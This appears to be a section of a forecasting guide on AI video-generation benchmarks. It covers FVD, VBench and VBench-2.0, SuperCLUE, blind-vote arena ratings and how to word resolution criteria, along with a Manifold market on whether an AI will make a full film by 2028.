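### Scores on small datasets

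For years, researchers reported FVD on small collections such as UCF-101, which consists of short clips of people doing 101 kinds of activity. "The lowest FVD on UCF-101" looks like a precise definition of the state of the art. But Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024), in *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, computed it for three models with I3D and again with VideoMAE-v2, a newer network that learned from unlabelled video:

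| Model | FVD on UCF-101, I3D features | FVD on UCF-101, VideoMAE-v2 features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TATS | 330 | 389 |
| PVDM | 349 | 369 |
| DIGAN | 562 | 378 |

TATS ranks first when FVD is computed with I3D features and last with VideoMAE-v2 features. *Generating Long Videos of Dynamic Scenes* (2022) cites a finding that FVD is sensitive even to image compression settings, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

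Ge and colleagues also tested whether FVD is more sensitive to the quality of single frames than to motion. They distorted real videos by either applying the same distortion to every frame or changing it from frame to frame, which makes the picture wobble. In one example, the wobbling set had slightly milder distortion and scored 310.52 against 317.10 for the steady set (lower is better), although most people would prefer the steady videos. With frame quality held equal, the wobble raised FVD by 16.8% on UCF-101 but only 3.6% on a dataset of faces.

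They then removed motion by repeating the first frame of each generated clip 16 times. From 16,384 of these frozen clips, they picked 2,048 to make FVD as low as possible. On a dataset of time-lapse skies, DIGAN's frozen clips scored 116, better than the 157 for its ordinary moving clips. On UCF-101 the frozen clips scored worse (716 against 562), so FVD is sensitive to motion, but it can easily be misleading when videos contain little movement. The likely cause is I3D's training, since a network can recognise "playing saxophone" from the saxophone without following the musician's movements. When FVD was computed with VideoMAE-v2 features, the same selection never reduced the score by more than 13%.

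### How VBench computes a score

*VBench* (Huang, He et al., 2023) argues that a single score hides a model's strengths and weaknesses, so it splits video quality into 16 dimensions, with about 100 prompts for each.

| Part | Dimensions | How the program measures them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | subject consistency, background consistency | similarity of image features between frames |
| Quality | temporal flickering | pixel differences between frames of a static scene |
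| Quality | motion smoothness | a model that predicts in-between frames |
| Quality | dynamic degree | a model that estimates how much moves |
| Quality | aesthetic quality, imaging quality | models that rate a frame's beauty and its freedom from blur and noise |
| Semantic | object class, multiple objects, colour, spatial relationship | an object detector, plus rules that compare its findings with the prompt |
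| Semantic | human action, scene | an action recogniser and an image tagger |
| Semantic | appearance style, temporal style, overall consistency | similarity between video features and text features |

VBench does have a single total, however, and its leaderboard ranks models by it. *M4V* (2025) describes the calculation. The model makes five clips per prompt, and the program averages the results and rescales each dimension between a fixed minimum and maximum:

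ŝ = (s − min) / (max − min)

The Quality score is the average of its seven rescaled dimensions, with dynamic degree counting half, and the Semantic score is the plain average of the other nine. Then:

Total = (4 × Quality + Semantic) / 5

For Google's Veo 3, this gives (4 × 85.70 + 82.49) / 5 = 85.06.

Under these weights, subject consistency counts for 12.3% of the total, dynamic degree for 6.2% and colour for 2.2%, so keeping a dog looking the same throughout a clip counts more than five times as much as giving it the requested colour. Other weights would change the order. In the leaderboard's July 2026 figures, OpenAI's Sora leads Luma's model by 84.28 to 83.61, but if Quality and Semantic counted equally, Luma's model would lead by 83.82 to 82.43. *VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that make long videos, reports a similar test of 15 sets of weights on its own scores, in which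 the correlation with the equal-weight ranking ranged from 0.825 to 0.990.

Huang and colleagues included dynamic degree because a completely static video can score well on consistency and smoothness, but its half weight makes it a weak safeguard. They suspected that LaVie, one of the four models they tested, scored high on consistency partly because little happened in some of its scenes. *DisCa* (2026), a paper on making video models faster, describes a rival method whose output was completely blurred or had collapsed, yet whose Quality score fell by only 6.3%. *DisCa* uses the Semantic score as its main measure because it is much more sensitive to such failures.

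### Agreement with human judgement

Huang and colleagues checked VBench against human judgment by showing annotators pairs of clips and asking which was better on one dimension at a time. On every dimension, each model's win rate with annotators closely matched its win rate under VBench's scores. This is good evidence that the individual scores track human judgment, though it comes from only four models, all from 2023 or earlier. It doesn't justify the weights used to combine those scores into a total, because the annotators never judged overall quality.

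VBench did less well in a test of newer models. In *WorldJen* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026), seven annotators compared videos that six models made from 50 prompts. VBench put 11 of the 15 pairs of models in the same order as the annotators did, compared with an average of 7.5 for random guessing. HunyuanVideo 1.5, which the annotators ranked fifth, came second on VBench.

Inbasekar and colleagues report that WorldJen, a rival benchmark, got all 15 pairs of models right. They could use only the VBench dimensions that work with any prompt, which left out the whole Semantic part. With six models, VBench's 11 out of 15 isn't clearly different from guessing, but it doesn't clearly prove that VBench fails either. The annotators agreed with each other only 66.9% of the time.

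### Scores near the top

Some of VBench's dimensions had little room for improvement from the start:

| Dimension | Four models in the 2023 paper | Veo 3, August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temporal flickering | 97.6–98.3% | 99.3% |
| Motion smoothness | 91.8–96.5% | 99.2% |
| Subject consistency | 86.2–92.2% | 97.4% |
| Multiple objects | 18.1–39.0% | 82.2% |
| Spatial relationship | 18.2–36.7% | 84.3% |

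The largest gains are in following the prompt, which makes up only a fifth of the total score. In Inbasekar and colleagues' test, the best and worst of the six models were less than two percentage points apart on motion smoothness and on background consistency. When scores are this close, small random differences in sampling can determine the ranking.

In July 2026, IPOW, an open-source model, led VBench's leaderboard with 88.26%, followed by Vidu Q1 with 87.41%. Veo 3 was eighth with 85.06%. Of IPOW's 3.2-point lead over Veo 3, 1.5 points came from the Semantic score, which measures how closely clips match their prompts, and 1.4 came from dynamic degree, which measures how many clips contain large movements. The other six Quality dimensions, which cover how good the picture looks and how steady it is, contributed 0.3 points together, so the two models are almost level on those.

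Leaderboard scores also depend on who generates the clips and how the prompts are written. VBench gives an entry Gold status if VBench's team generated and scored the clips, and Silver if a partner generated them. All seven entries above Veo 3 were Silver, and the partner was often the developer. Alibaba's small Wan2.1 model scored 84.26% when the Wan team made the clips and 83.31% when VBench's team did. The larger Wan2.2 scored 82.61% with the original prompts and 84.23% after a language model rewrote them, a gain of 1.6 points, which is twice the gap between Sora and Veo 3.

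A leaderboard can also be out of date. None of the thirty highest entries on VBench's was a version of Gemini Omni or Seedance 2.5, although Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash led the blind-vote rankings of Arena (2026) on 1 December. A forecaster who had named IPOW as the best text-to-video model would have been right by VBench's total score but wrong by Arena's votes.

Researchers still use VBench to compare versions of the same model. *NOVA* (November 2026), a paper on speeding up video generators, reports total scores at most 0.05 points below those of the original models. This comparison is sensible because the prompts and settings stay the same. But given the *DisCa* results for blurred clips, a nearly unchanged score is only weak evidence that the videos are equally good.

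### VBench-2.0 and tests of physics

By March 2025, VBench's developers thought that many of the older dimensions were close to saturation. *VBench-2.0* (Zheng, Huang et al., 2025) added 18 new ones in five groups: human fidelity, controllability, creativity, physics and commonsense. For many of these, a video-understanding model answers fixed yes/no questions about the clip. If a river is supposed to turn from blue to brown, the questions are whether it is mostly blue at the start, whether it is mostly brown at the end, and whether the colour changes. The motion rationality dimension checks for errors such as food that doesn't get smaller when someone bites into it.

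| | HunyuanVideo | CogVideoX-1.5 | Sora (480p) | Kling 1.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human anatomy | 88.6% | 59.7% | 86.5% | 87.0% |
| Mechanics (gravity, buoyancy, stress) | 76.1% | 80.8% | 62.2% | 65.6% |
| Motion rationality | 34.5% | 33.9% | 34.5% | 38.5% |
| Change of an attribute, such as colour | 22.7% | 24.2% | 8.1% | 19.4% |
| Complex plot | 10.1% | 12.4% | 11.7% | 11.8% |
| Clip length | 5.3 s | 10.1 s | 5.0 s | 10.0 s |

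These scores left plenty of room for improvement, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because Zheng and colleagues used a language model to expand the prompts for every model except Sora, which has its own system for this. They suggest that physical laws "may not be so challenging", since a well-written prompt can lead a model to a plausible result. But the language model may have worked out what should physically happen. If the expanded prompt describes the ice shrinking into a puddle, the video model only has to draw it. That difference won't matter to someone making a film, but it matters for a forecast about whether video models can predict what happens next.

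Text-to-video models were still weak at physics in 2026. Inbasekar and colleagues generated most of their videos that March and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash grade them from 1 to 5. The six models averaged 4.7 for colour harmony but only 3.1 for both physical mechanics and inertia. Veo 3.1 Fast did best on mechanics, with 3.45. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet graded a subset and gave lower marks on everything, but it also gave every model its two lowest marks on mechanics and inertia. For these dimensions the judges received only about 12 frames from the first two seconds, so they would have missed any later mistakes.

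Models used as judges tend to answer yes when asked whether a video's physics is correct, so the choice of question matters. Meng, Cai and colleagues (2026) wrote 8,920 questions about 1,115 scenes for *PhyMetric*, half with the answer yes and half with the answer no, so a judge that always says yes gets half of them right. When they replaced these specific questions with one general question about plausibility, the judges' accuracy fell to chance. *PVBench* (2026) relies less on model judges. It uses 600 prompts and 46 dimensions, and measures the objects in a video to check whether they obey geometry, the laws of motion and conservation laws.

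### SuperCLUE's zeros

Rules about missing videos can matter as much as the way a benchmark scores the others. The Chinese benchmark SuperCLUE updated its image-to-video ranking, in which models animate a given picture, on 23 October 2026. 快科技 (2026), in *中国AI视频模型比拼*, reported these totals:

| Model | Total | Official position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax H3 | 71.46 | 1 |
| Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash (Google) | 67.38 | unranked |
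| Wan 3.0 (Alibaba) | 66.63 | 2 |
| Grok Imagine Video 1.5 (xAI) | 65.79 | unranked |
| Seedance 2.5 (ByteDance) | 64.63 | 3 (tie) |
| Kling V3 Pro (Kuaishou) | 64.06 | 3 (tie) |

SuperCLUE lists foreign models only for reference and does not rank them, so Wan 3.0 is officially second even though Gemini scored higher. It also treats models within one point of each other as tied. If it ranked foreign models too, this rule would produce inconsistent ties, because Wan would tie with both Gemini and Grok, but Gemini and Grok would not tie with each other.

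The zeros are a bigger problem. Gemini, Seedance and PixVerse V6 could not produce a video for some prompts because of restrictions on real people, limits on clip length or content moderation. SuperCLUE gave each of these a score of zero. If the total is roughly an average over prompts, f is the share that failed and r is the average score on the rest, then:

total = (1 − f) × r

If f were 6%, Gemini's r would be 71.7, slightly higher than MiniMax H3's total. Seedance would need an f of about 10% to reach that level. The published totals don't include f, so we can't tell from them which model makes the best videos when it does produce one.

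Scoring a missing video as zero is reasonable for a customer who needs that video, but it means a model's score can change even when the quality of its videos doesn't. For example, Google's move to 15-second clips in November could turn some zeros into ordinary scores, while a stricter policy on real faces would add zeros.

### Writing a question around a benchmark

A forecasting question has to name the exact version of a benchmark, because "VBench" could mean the original, VBench-2.0 or *VBench++* (2024), which added tests of image-to-video generation and trustworthiness. If a language model does the grading, the version of that model matters too. Even when Inbasekar and colleagues ran the same judge twice on the same 300 videos, the third- and fourth-placed models swapped places.

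The prompt set needs the same care, including rules on whether anyone may rewrite the prompts and what happens when a model refuses one. Clip length does too, because longer clips leave more room for errors. Sound needs a separate measure because VBench and VBench-2.0 don't cover it, so Veo 3's soundtrack didn't count toward its scores.

Question writers also have to specify who generates the clips and who scores them. Outsiders can run VBench themselves, but according to Inbasekar and colleagues, a full run needs 6,230 videos. At five seconds each and Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash's price of $0.07 per second, the videos would cost about $2,200, and no Metaculus administrator would do that to settle a question. If a developer has withdrawn its model, as with Sora, nobody outside the company can run the benchmark on it.

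Maintainers may also stop updating a benchmark, especially once its scores bunch together. A question that takes all this into account might read:

The question resolves Yes if VBench's original leaderboard, filtered to Gold entries, shows a total score of at least 88% at noon UTC on 31 December 2028. Entries that used rewritten prompts count. If the site is offline, the last archived copy from 2028 applies. If the maintainers added no Gold entry during 2028, the question is void.

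Without the last sentence, a No could simply mean that VBench's team had stopped testing new models.

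## Blind-vote rankings and the claim to be the best text-to-video model

Companies that claim to have the best text-to-video model often cite a blind-vote arena, because VBench does not measure which of two clips people would rather watch. In an arena, people watch two unlabelled videos made from the same prompt and vote for one. The two main sites are Arena and Artificial Analysis. Anyone can check in a minute which model is first, so their tables suit a ranking criterion. But in 2025 and 2026 the two sites often had different leaders, and at times up to six models on one site were too close to separate.

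### From votes to ratings

Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes how the site calculates its ratings. It fits all the votes at once with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each video model a single number, R. The chance that model A wins a vote against model B depends only on the difference between their numbers:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

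Fitting means finding the ratings under which the actual votes would have been most likely. If n(A, B) is the number of votes A won against B, the program chooses the ratings that maximise this quantity, summed over all pairs in both directions:

n(A, B) × log P(A beats B)

Two models' ratings can be compared even if voters rarely see the two side by side. If A usually beats C, and C usually beats B, A's fitted rating is well above B's.

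Arena's Elo-style ratings work in the same way. In Arena's table of 12 May 2026, ByteDance led with 1457 points, ahead of an Alibaba team with 1435 and Google with 1372:

ByteDance against Alibaba: 1 / (1 + 10^(−22/400)) = 0.53
ByteDance against Google: 1 / (1 + 10^(−85/400)) = 0.62

| Place | Developer | Rating | Votes | Leader's expected share against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ByteDance | 1457 ± 9 | 22,185 | |
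| 2 | Alibaba-ATH | 1435 ± 9 | 6,266 | 53% |
| 3 | Google | 1372 ± 11 | 13,978 | 62% |
| 4 | OpenAI | 1368 ± 8 | 33,475 | 63% |
| 18 | Runway | 1235 ± 12 | 20,839 | 78% |
| 39 | Genmo AI | 1007 ± 16 | 5,862 | 93% |

The top-ranked model would lose 47% of blind votes against the runner-up and about 7% against the last of the 39 models.

Only differences between ratings matter, so each site has to choose a reference point for its scale. Artificial Analysis sets one model, Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro), to 1000. Because the reference point is arbitrary, ratios between ratings are meaningless. On 1 December 2026, Arena gave MiniMax H3, the best open model, "95% of the frontier score", because it had 1456 points and the leader had 1541. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, the figure would drop to 84% while every predicted vote stayed the same. A more useful figure is MiniMax H3's expected share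 of votes against the leader, which is about 38%.

### Ties at the top

The ± figures are 95% margins of error. If the errors for the top two models in May were independent, the margin on the difference between their scores was √(9² + 9²), or about 13 points. ByteDance's 22-point lead was therefore probably real, but its true share of votes against Alibaba could have been anywhere from 51% to 55%.

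On 27 January 2026, Arena's ranking had no clear leader. One model each from Google and OpenAI scored 1370, followed by a second Google model at 1366, one from xAI at 1357 and a third from Google at 1350. Arena's rank spread, the range of places a model could plausibly hold, included first place for all five. With margins of error of 11 to 14 points, five equally good models would typically finish about 14 points apart from best to worst by chance. The actual gap was 20 points, so the order within the group meant little.

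More votes reduce the uncertainty, but only slowly. It takes nearly 1,000 direct votes between two models to show with 95% confidence that one is better if the true difference is 22 points, and about 29,000 if it is 4 points. The Google model that ranked first in January had 12,508 votes across all its opponents.

The published margins of error may also be slightly too narrow. Artificial Analysis treats each vote as independent, but acknowledges that votes from the same person or on the same prompt may be correlated.

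### Who led in 2025 and 2026

Arena's tables give these leaders for text-to-video:

| Date | First place | Rating | Best model from another company | Models whose rank spread included first place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27 January 2026 | Google and OpenAI | 1370 | | 5 |
| 6 March 2026 | Google | 1381 | OpenAI, 1367 | 6 |
| 12 May 2026 | ByteDance | 1457 | Alibaba, 1435 | 1 |
| 1 December 2026 | Google | 1541 | Kling, 1505 | not shown |

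Google announced Gemini Omni Flash later in May, and by December three versions of Gemini Omni held the top three places. Even the oldest, with a score of 1511, was 6 points ahead of Kling 4.0, the highest-ranked model from any other company.

Positions just below the top changed quickly. IT之家 reported that Alibaba's Wan 3.0 entered Arena's video top three on its debut in the week to 6 September. IT之家's weekly summary for 9–15 November listed it eighth, behind ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 in sixth and Seedance 2.5 in seventh. On 1 December Wan 3.0 was still eighth, and the two Seedance models had swapped places.

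| Place on 1 December 2026 | Model | Rating | Median cost per video |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 1541 | $0.70 |
| 2 | Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash | 1514 | $1.00 |
| 3 | Gemini Omni Flash | 1511 | $1.00 |
| 4 | Kling 4.0 | 1505 | $1.54 |
| 5 | Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | 1487 | $0.96 |
| 6 | Seedance 2.5 (720p) | 1487 | $2.31 |
| 7 | Seedance 2.0 (720p) | 1480 | $1.66 |
| 8 | Wan 3.0 | 1476 | $2.00 |
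| 11 | MiniMax H3 | 1456 | $0.80 |
| 14 | Sora 2 Pro | 1368 | $0.80 |

OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro shared first place in January but had dropped to 14th by December because other models overtook it. Its own rating was almost unchanged. The December leader would beat it in about 73% of votes, so models improved a good deal in ten months. Someone who had forecast only that "OpenAI will have a top-three video model" would not have learned about this progress from the outcome.

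On Artificial Analysis, more companies held the lead. In February 2025, CGWORLD (2025) reported that Google's Veo 2 had overtaken Kling 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's Sora. Runway (2025) announced on 1 December that its Gen-4.5 was first with 1,247 points. xAI's Grok Imagine 1.0 took the lead when it launched in early 2026, and Seedance 2.0 later replaced it. Machine Heart's *HappyHorse 1.0 Tops AI Video Ranking, Leaving Seedance 2.0 74 Points Behind* describes how a previously unknown model then took first place for video without sound, which Seedance 2.0 had held for five days.

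That article calls HappyHorse's 74-point lead crushing, and it was large for the table, where only about 70 points separated second place from 19th. It meant that voters preferred HappyHorse to Seedance 2.0 in about 60% of comparisons.

### Different leaders on different tables

*xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* reports that Grok Imagine 1.0 ranked first for text-to-video on Artificial Analysis at launch but fourth on Arena. The two rankings may be compatible. On Arena, Grok Imagine had 1,362 points and the leader, Veo 3.1, had 1,371, a gap at which Grok Imagine would win 49% of votes against Veo. Arena's rank spread for Grok Imagine in January ran from first to seventh, which is consistent with first place on Artificial Analysis.

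Runway's case is harder to explain by chance. Three months after Runway announced that Gen-4.5 was the world's top-rated video model, the company's only entry on Arena ranked 18th, with 1214 points. The top-ranked model, from Google, would have beaten it in 72% of votes.

Sound probably accounts for part of the difference. Artificial Analysis keeps separate tables for video with and without sound, whereas Arena ranks both kinds together. CodeSOTA (2026) notes that versions of Veo 3.1 with sound held four of the top five places on Arena in March. Arena's December table lists Google's older Veo 3 and Veo 3 Fast with and without sound, and the versions with sound rank higher. The May table shows only developers' names, but four Google entries seem to match these versions, with 1349 and 1341 points for the two with sound and 1254 and 1250 for the two without. If the match is right, sound added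 roughly 90 points, enough for a model to win more than 60% of votes against the same model without sound. That is about four times ByteDance's lead over Alibaba in May.

A copy of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* from about June 2026 shows that including sound can also change which model leads. Alibaba's HappyHorse and ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 both scored 1211 with sound, but HappyHorse led by 1357 to 1273 without it. At about the same time, ByteDance was clearly first on Arena. Each company could therefore cite a respectable leaderboard to claim that it had the best text-to-video model.

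Models that animate a given picture were just as close that autumn. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, six models had first place within their range of possible ranks, with MiniMax H3 nominally ahead by 2 points. The six models' prices ran from $2.55 to $34.12 per minute of video. Gemini Omni Flash led the table for silent video, and its 1.1 version was nominally fourth with sound.

### Why old ratings expire

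Runway's 1,247 points can't be compared with later scores on Artificial Analysis. In late September 2026, Utopai X ranked second worldwide on the site with 1,150 points, according to 机器之心's *一家影视公司为什么能做出全球第二的视频模型* (2026). The lower score doesn't mean Utopai X was worse than Gen-4.5, because Artificial Analysis had changed its test by then.

A new version can change the prompts, the competing models and the model that fixes the scale. If only the model that fixes the scale changed, we could convert old ratings by subtraction. We can check this with three models. Around June, Artificial Analysis set Seedance 1.5 Pro to 1000, and later it used Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro) instead. The November figures for the other two come from its *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*.

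| Model, with sound | About June 2026 | Late November 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro) | 1093 | 1000 (fixed) | −93 |
| LTX-2.3 Pro | 958 | 885 | −73 |
| LTX-2.3 Fast | 976 | 836 | −140 |

A simple change of scale would have lowered all three by 93 points. Instead, LTX-2.3 Fast went from 18 points ahead of LTX-2.3 Pro to 49 points behind it, a swing well outside the margins of error. So there is no reliable way to convert a 2025 rating into a late 2026 one. A question such as "Will any model reach 1,400 on Artificial Analysis by 2028?" could resolve Yes or No because of a decision by the site's staff, even if no model improved.

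Ratings can also change within a version. The current Artificial Analysis test counts only votes between models on its roster, so removing a model also removes every vote that involved it. When a developer's model moves to a new host, votes on its earlier videos stop counting. The site recomputes its ratings every hour, so a forecasting question needs a time as well as a date.

### Was the leading model a transformer?

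The ranking problem also affects questions about how the best model works. Manifold's *Will a transformer based model be SOTA for video generation*, which was about the end of 2025, would resolve Yes or No if there was a widely agreed benchmark or the answer was "obvious in popularity", and N/A if there was no clear consensus. The market's probability of Yes was 82%.

In reasoning dated 1 January 2026, the resolver conceded that no single benchmark was generally accepted. The resolver instead based the Yes resolution on Sora's popularity and on the claim that rivals such as HunyuanVideo also used transformers. If we accept the Yes, the 82% price has a Brier score of 0.03, which is excellent.

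The argument about Sora was weaker than it sounded, because Runway had been first on Artificial Analysis a month earlier and OpenAI only shared first place on Arena in January. But the answer didn't depend much on which model was best, since text-to-video diffusion models typically used a transformer.

The investor Activant Capital classes Veo, Kling, Seedance and Gen-4.5 as diffusion models and gives Grok Imagine as the clearest example of the autoregressive approach, which predicts tokens in sequence. Autoregressive models commonly use transformers too, so Yes would still be the best guess for Grok Imagine, but xAI disclosed nothing about the technology behind version 1.0. Grok Imagine led the Artificial Analysis ranking a few weeks after the deadline. Had the deadline fallen then, anyone using that ranking to resolve the question would have had to guess how the leading model worked. A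 question about architecture should therefore require published evidence and state how it resolves if there is none.

### Objections to blind votes

#### Voters' taste

A vote records which video someone preferred, and people may prefer a video that doesn't match part of the prompt. In The Markup's dance test, the 36 videos were convincingly lifelike, but none showed the requested dance. A voter who doesn't know the dance can only choose the video that looks better.

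Artificial Analysis tries to limit this problem. It shows voters short hints about what each prompt tests and makes them watch at least 8 seconds of each video. About one comparison in five is a check with a strong consensus answer, and the site throws out every vote from a session that fails these checks. The public can vote on the site, but only votes from evaluators it has screened count towards the ratings. These measures should make voters more careful, though they move the result away from what an ordinary viewer would prefer without hints.

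The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of voters. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes on dialogue and 45% on animation. If half the prompts are dialogue and half animation, A wins 52.5% of votes overall. If only a quarter are dialogue, A wins 48.75% and B comes out ahead. Artificial Analysis samples evenly across ten uses, from advertising to architecture, and ten abilities, from physics to lip sync. That is reasonable, but customers don't divide their work that way, and most would do better to look at the table for their own use.

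MiniMax H3 may be an example. It ranked only 11th on Arena at the start of December. *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026), gen-ai.news' summary of a ranking that used Artificial Analysis' ratings, had an open-weights model in the top three in mid-November. That model was presumably MiniMax H3, which led the site's table of open-weights models with 1159 points.

#### Short clips

Artificial Analysis tests every model on 10-second videos. By November 2026, 15 to 30 seconds was a standard length, according to gen-ai.news. The ranking therefore can't reflect whether a model like Seedance 2.5 keeps a scene consistent for half a minute, or whether another model's characters start to change after 12 seconds. This matters little for advertising and film, which mostly use short shots, but it makes the ranking close to irrelevant for forecasting long videos.

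#### Prompt rewriting

Artificial Analysis turns on automatic prompt enhancement only if the model's developer recommends it. Part of a high rating may therefore be due to a language model that rewrites the prompt before the video model receives it. Wan2.2's scores on VBench showed that this effect can be large enough to change a model's rank. The site's rule is sensible for someone choosing a product, because customers can use the same enhancement, but it is less suitable for forecasting what the video model itself can do.

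#### Unreleased entries

Artificial Analysis accepts models that "are, or will be" publicly available. Around June 2026, developers could not buy API access to either of its top two models for video with sound. One of them, HappyHorse, had entered anonymously, and Alibaba confirmed only later that it had developed the model, according to Reka's *Where models stand*. Veo 2 led in February 2025, when Google offered it only through partner services.

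By the autumn, Artificial Analysis listed API prices of $14.40 a minute for HappyHorse and $22.45 for Seedance 2.0, the two June leaders. Their early ratings were therefore a fair preview of products that customers could soon buy. But later availability doesn't help answer a question about the best available model on a particular day, and a developer could in principle enter a version that is too expensive to sell.

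Companies with many entries also have an advantage when models are close. Google had four of the six models that could have been first on Arena in March. If all six were equally good and chance decided the order, Google would be first two times in three.

### Betting on first place

A ranking market looks easy to price when one model has a clear lead. The main risk is usually a new release. On Artificial Analysis, the lead passed from Google to Runway, xAI, ByteDance and Alibaba between February 2025 and April 2026, which makes at least four changes in about 14 months. If changes came at random at that rate, the chance that the leading company kept its place without interruption would be:

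One month: e^(−4/14) = 75%
Six months: e^(−24/14) = 18%

The true chances were probably lower, because the dated reports may have missed some changes. But a company can also lose the lead and win it back, as Google did on Arena between March and December. The sample is small and comes from an unusually competitive period, but it's a reason to doubt any forecast that gives one company an 80% chance of leading on a date six months away.

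When the top models' scores are close, the tie rule can affect a market's outcome more than the models do. On 27 January, Arena displayed the same score for Google and OpenAI. A market that paid out on "the model in first place" would have depended on decimals that readers couldn't see, or on how Arena orders equal scores. A fair market could have split the payout between the two companies, or required a minimum lead and offered "no clear leader" as an answer.

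### A wording for a state-of-the-art question

The phrase "state of the art" needs a named table, a minimum lead and a rule on availability. For example:

The question resolves Yes if, at noon UTC on 31 December 2027, the highest-rated model in Arena's overall Text-to-Video table is Google's and is at least 20 points ahead of the best model from any other company. Models with and without sound both count, as do models that rewrite prompts automatically. A model counts only if any adult in the United States can generate a clip with it by that time, free or for a fee, through an app or an API. If Arena has replaced the table, its successor applies, provided it still uses blind votes and the same rating scale. If the site is offline, the last archived copy from December 2027 applies. If no such copy exists, or the rating scale has changed, the question is void.

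A lead of 20 points means winning about 53% of votes. That is a small advantage for a viewer, but it is larger than the margin of error on the difference between two models that each have a margin of 10 to 14 points. Requiring a 20-point lead also gives the same answers as Arena's rank spreads in the first three tables above. No company had a clear lead in January or March 2026, when the top two were 0 and 14 points apart. In May ByteDance was 22 points ahead, but developers could not yet buy access to its model, so it would have qualified only if the American public could use the model through an app. In December Google was 36 points ahead of Kling, so a question with the same wording and that date would have given a Yes for Google.

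A question about the best model in a broader sense could also require first place on Artificial Analysis' table for video with sound. In mid-2026 nobody would have met both conditions, because ByteDance led clearly on Arena but first place on Artificial Analysis was tied.

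## A full-length film from a single prompt by 2028

A feature film needs a story, acting and editing in addition to the consistent scene that a two-minute video needs. In early 2023 Alexander, who had already bet on image models, asked on Manifold whether an AI could make a whole film from a prompt by early 2028. Traders put the chance at 32% in June 2026. Filmmakers released several features with AI-generated images that year, but all the well-documented ones took a lot of human work.

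### The question and its price

Manifold's *Will an AI be able to generate a full high-quality movie* gives the example prompt "make me a 120 minute Star Trek / Star Wars crossover". The result should be more or less comparable to a big-budget studio film, but it doesn't have to pass for human work "as long as it's pretty good". The AI has to be confirmed to exist, but the public doesn't need access to it. Alexander decides whether a film is good enough.

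| Date | Price | Traders | Mana traded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2024, before the Sora preview | about 30% | | |
| February 2024, after the Sora preview | about 40% | | |
| 24 May 2025 | 38% | 3,700 | 8.9 million |
| 18 April 2026 | 26% | 4,400 | 12 million |
| 10 June 2026 | 32% | 4,463 | 12.2 million |

The June figures come from *Markets by Scott Alexander*, his Manifold profile page, where this market is by far the largest.

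News about video models didn't always move the price. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024), Alexander reported the ten-point jump after OpenAI previewed Sora. But Google's Veo 3 hardly moved the price in May 2025, although its clips impressed several traders. Alexander couldn't explain a fall around the start of 2024, which a reader of Astral Codex Ten attributed to one trader selling all their shares.

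Even a market with thousands of traders can be wrong for years if traders have little incentive to correct it. In May 2025, someone who thought the true chance was 5% could buy 100 No shares for 62 mana and expect to get 95 back, a gain of 53%, but only after more than two and a half years. A trader in a related market, Manifold's *Will an AI be able to generate a full low-quality movie*, complained that well-informed people avoided such long bets after Manifold ended its loans to traders.

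### What would count as a Yes

Traders disagree most about what "high quality" means. One thought the film only had to be watchable and coherent, with no errors bad enough to confuse viewers about the plot. Another replied that it had to "seem like a real movie", even if some habit of camera work showed that an AI had made it. A third pointed out on Manifold that studios make continuity errors too, and mentioned an episode of the series *Fringe* in which a dead character appears alive without explanation. One of the largest holders of No shares was much stricter in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, saying that the AI had to be able to make any film in any style at studio quality. This trader said that a film in which characters' haircuts changed from scene to scene would be nowhere near good enough.

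The rules also set no limit on the length of the prompt. Recent language models can take in a million tokens, so a prompt could in principle include a finished screenplay with notes on every shot. When a trader on Manifold asked Alexander about this, others answered that the Star Trek example implied a short request and that the AI would have to write its own script. That seems the natural reading.

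Another question is whether the film has to come from a single model. By April 2026 one trader had asked whether a film would count if Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scripted and edited it and used video models only for the shots. Another trader suggested a sensible test on Manifold. A system combining any number of models would count, even if it took people years to build, provided that one person could then make one film with 20 seconds of prompting, or a thousand films with 20,000 seconds.

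Alexander would probably accept a film made by more than one model, because in February 2024 he proposed a two-model pipeline as a route to Yes. In what he called "the dumbest possible way" to make such a film, GPT-4 would write a plot summary, expand it into an outline of 100 points and then into 100 one-minute scenes, and Sora would generate each scene. He thought this needed incremental improvement, not a grand breakthrough.

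The rules for the film question also don't specify how often the AI must succeed, whereas Alexander's image bet required only one good picture in ten. A laboratory could generate a hundred films and show the best one. If Alexander accepts that as proof that an AI is "able to" make a film, the task becomes much easier.

### The case from many conditions

An automated trader called Terminator2 put the chance at about 12–15% in the spring of 2026, when the market price was 28.5%. It argued that going from a good 60-second clip to a two-hour film was "not a scaling problem", because making each clip look better does not supply the coherent plot, character development, performances, and decisions about framing and pace that a film needs. In 2025, a trader who had written software for generating films similarly argued on Manifold that films rely on unwritten conventions for directing viewers' attention,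 which the models of the time had not learned.

Even if an AI could do all of this fairly well, small failure rates add up. Two hours is 240 clips of 30 seconds. If each clip is acceptable 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are acceptable is:

0.99²⁴⁰ = 0.09

The 9% figure underestimates the chance of a good film, because viewers forgive some mistakes. On average, only 2.4 of the 240 clips would be bad. If an audience would tolerate up to five bad clips, the film would pass about 96% of the time.

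A system can also generate many clips and discard the bad ones. One trader on Manifold imagined a video model that produces something good enough for the cinema once in 50 attempts, paired with a second model that picks out the good clips. The cost of computing would then be the only limit. A sceptic replied that models were unlikely to stay long at a stage where 2% of their output was excellent and the rest was poor.

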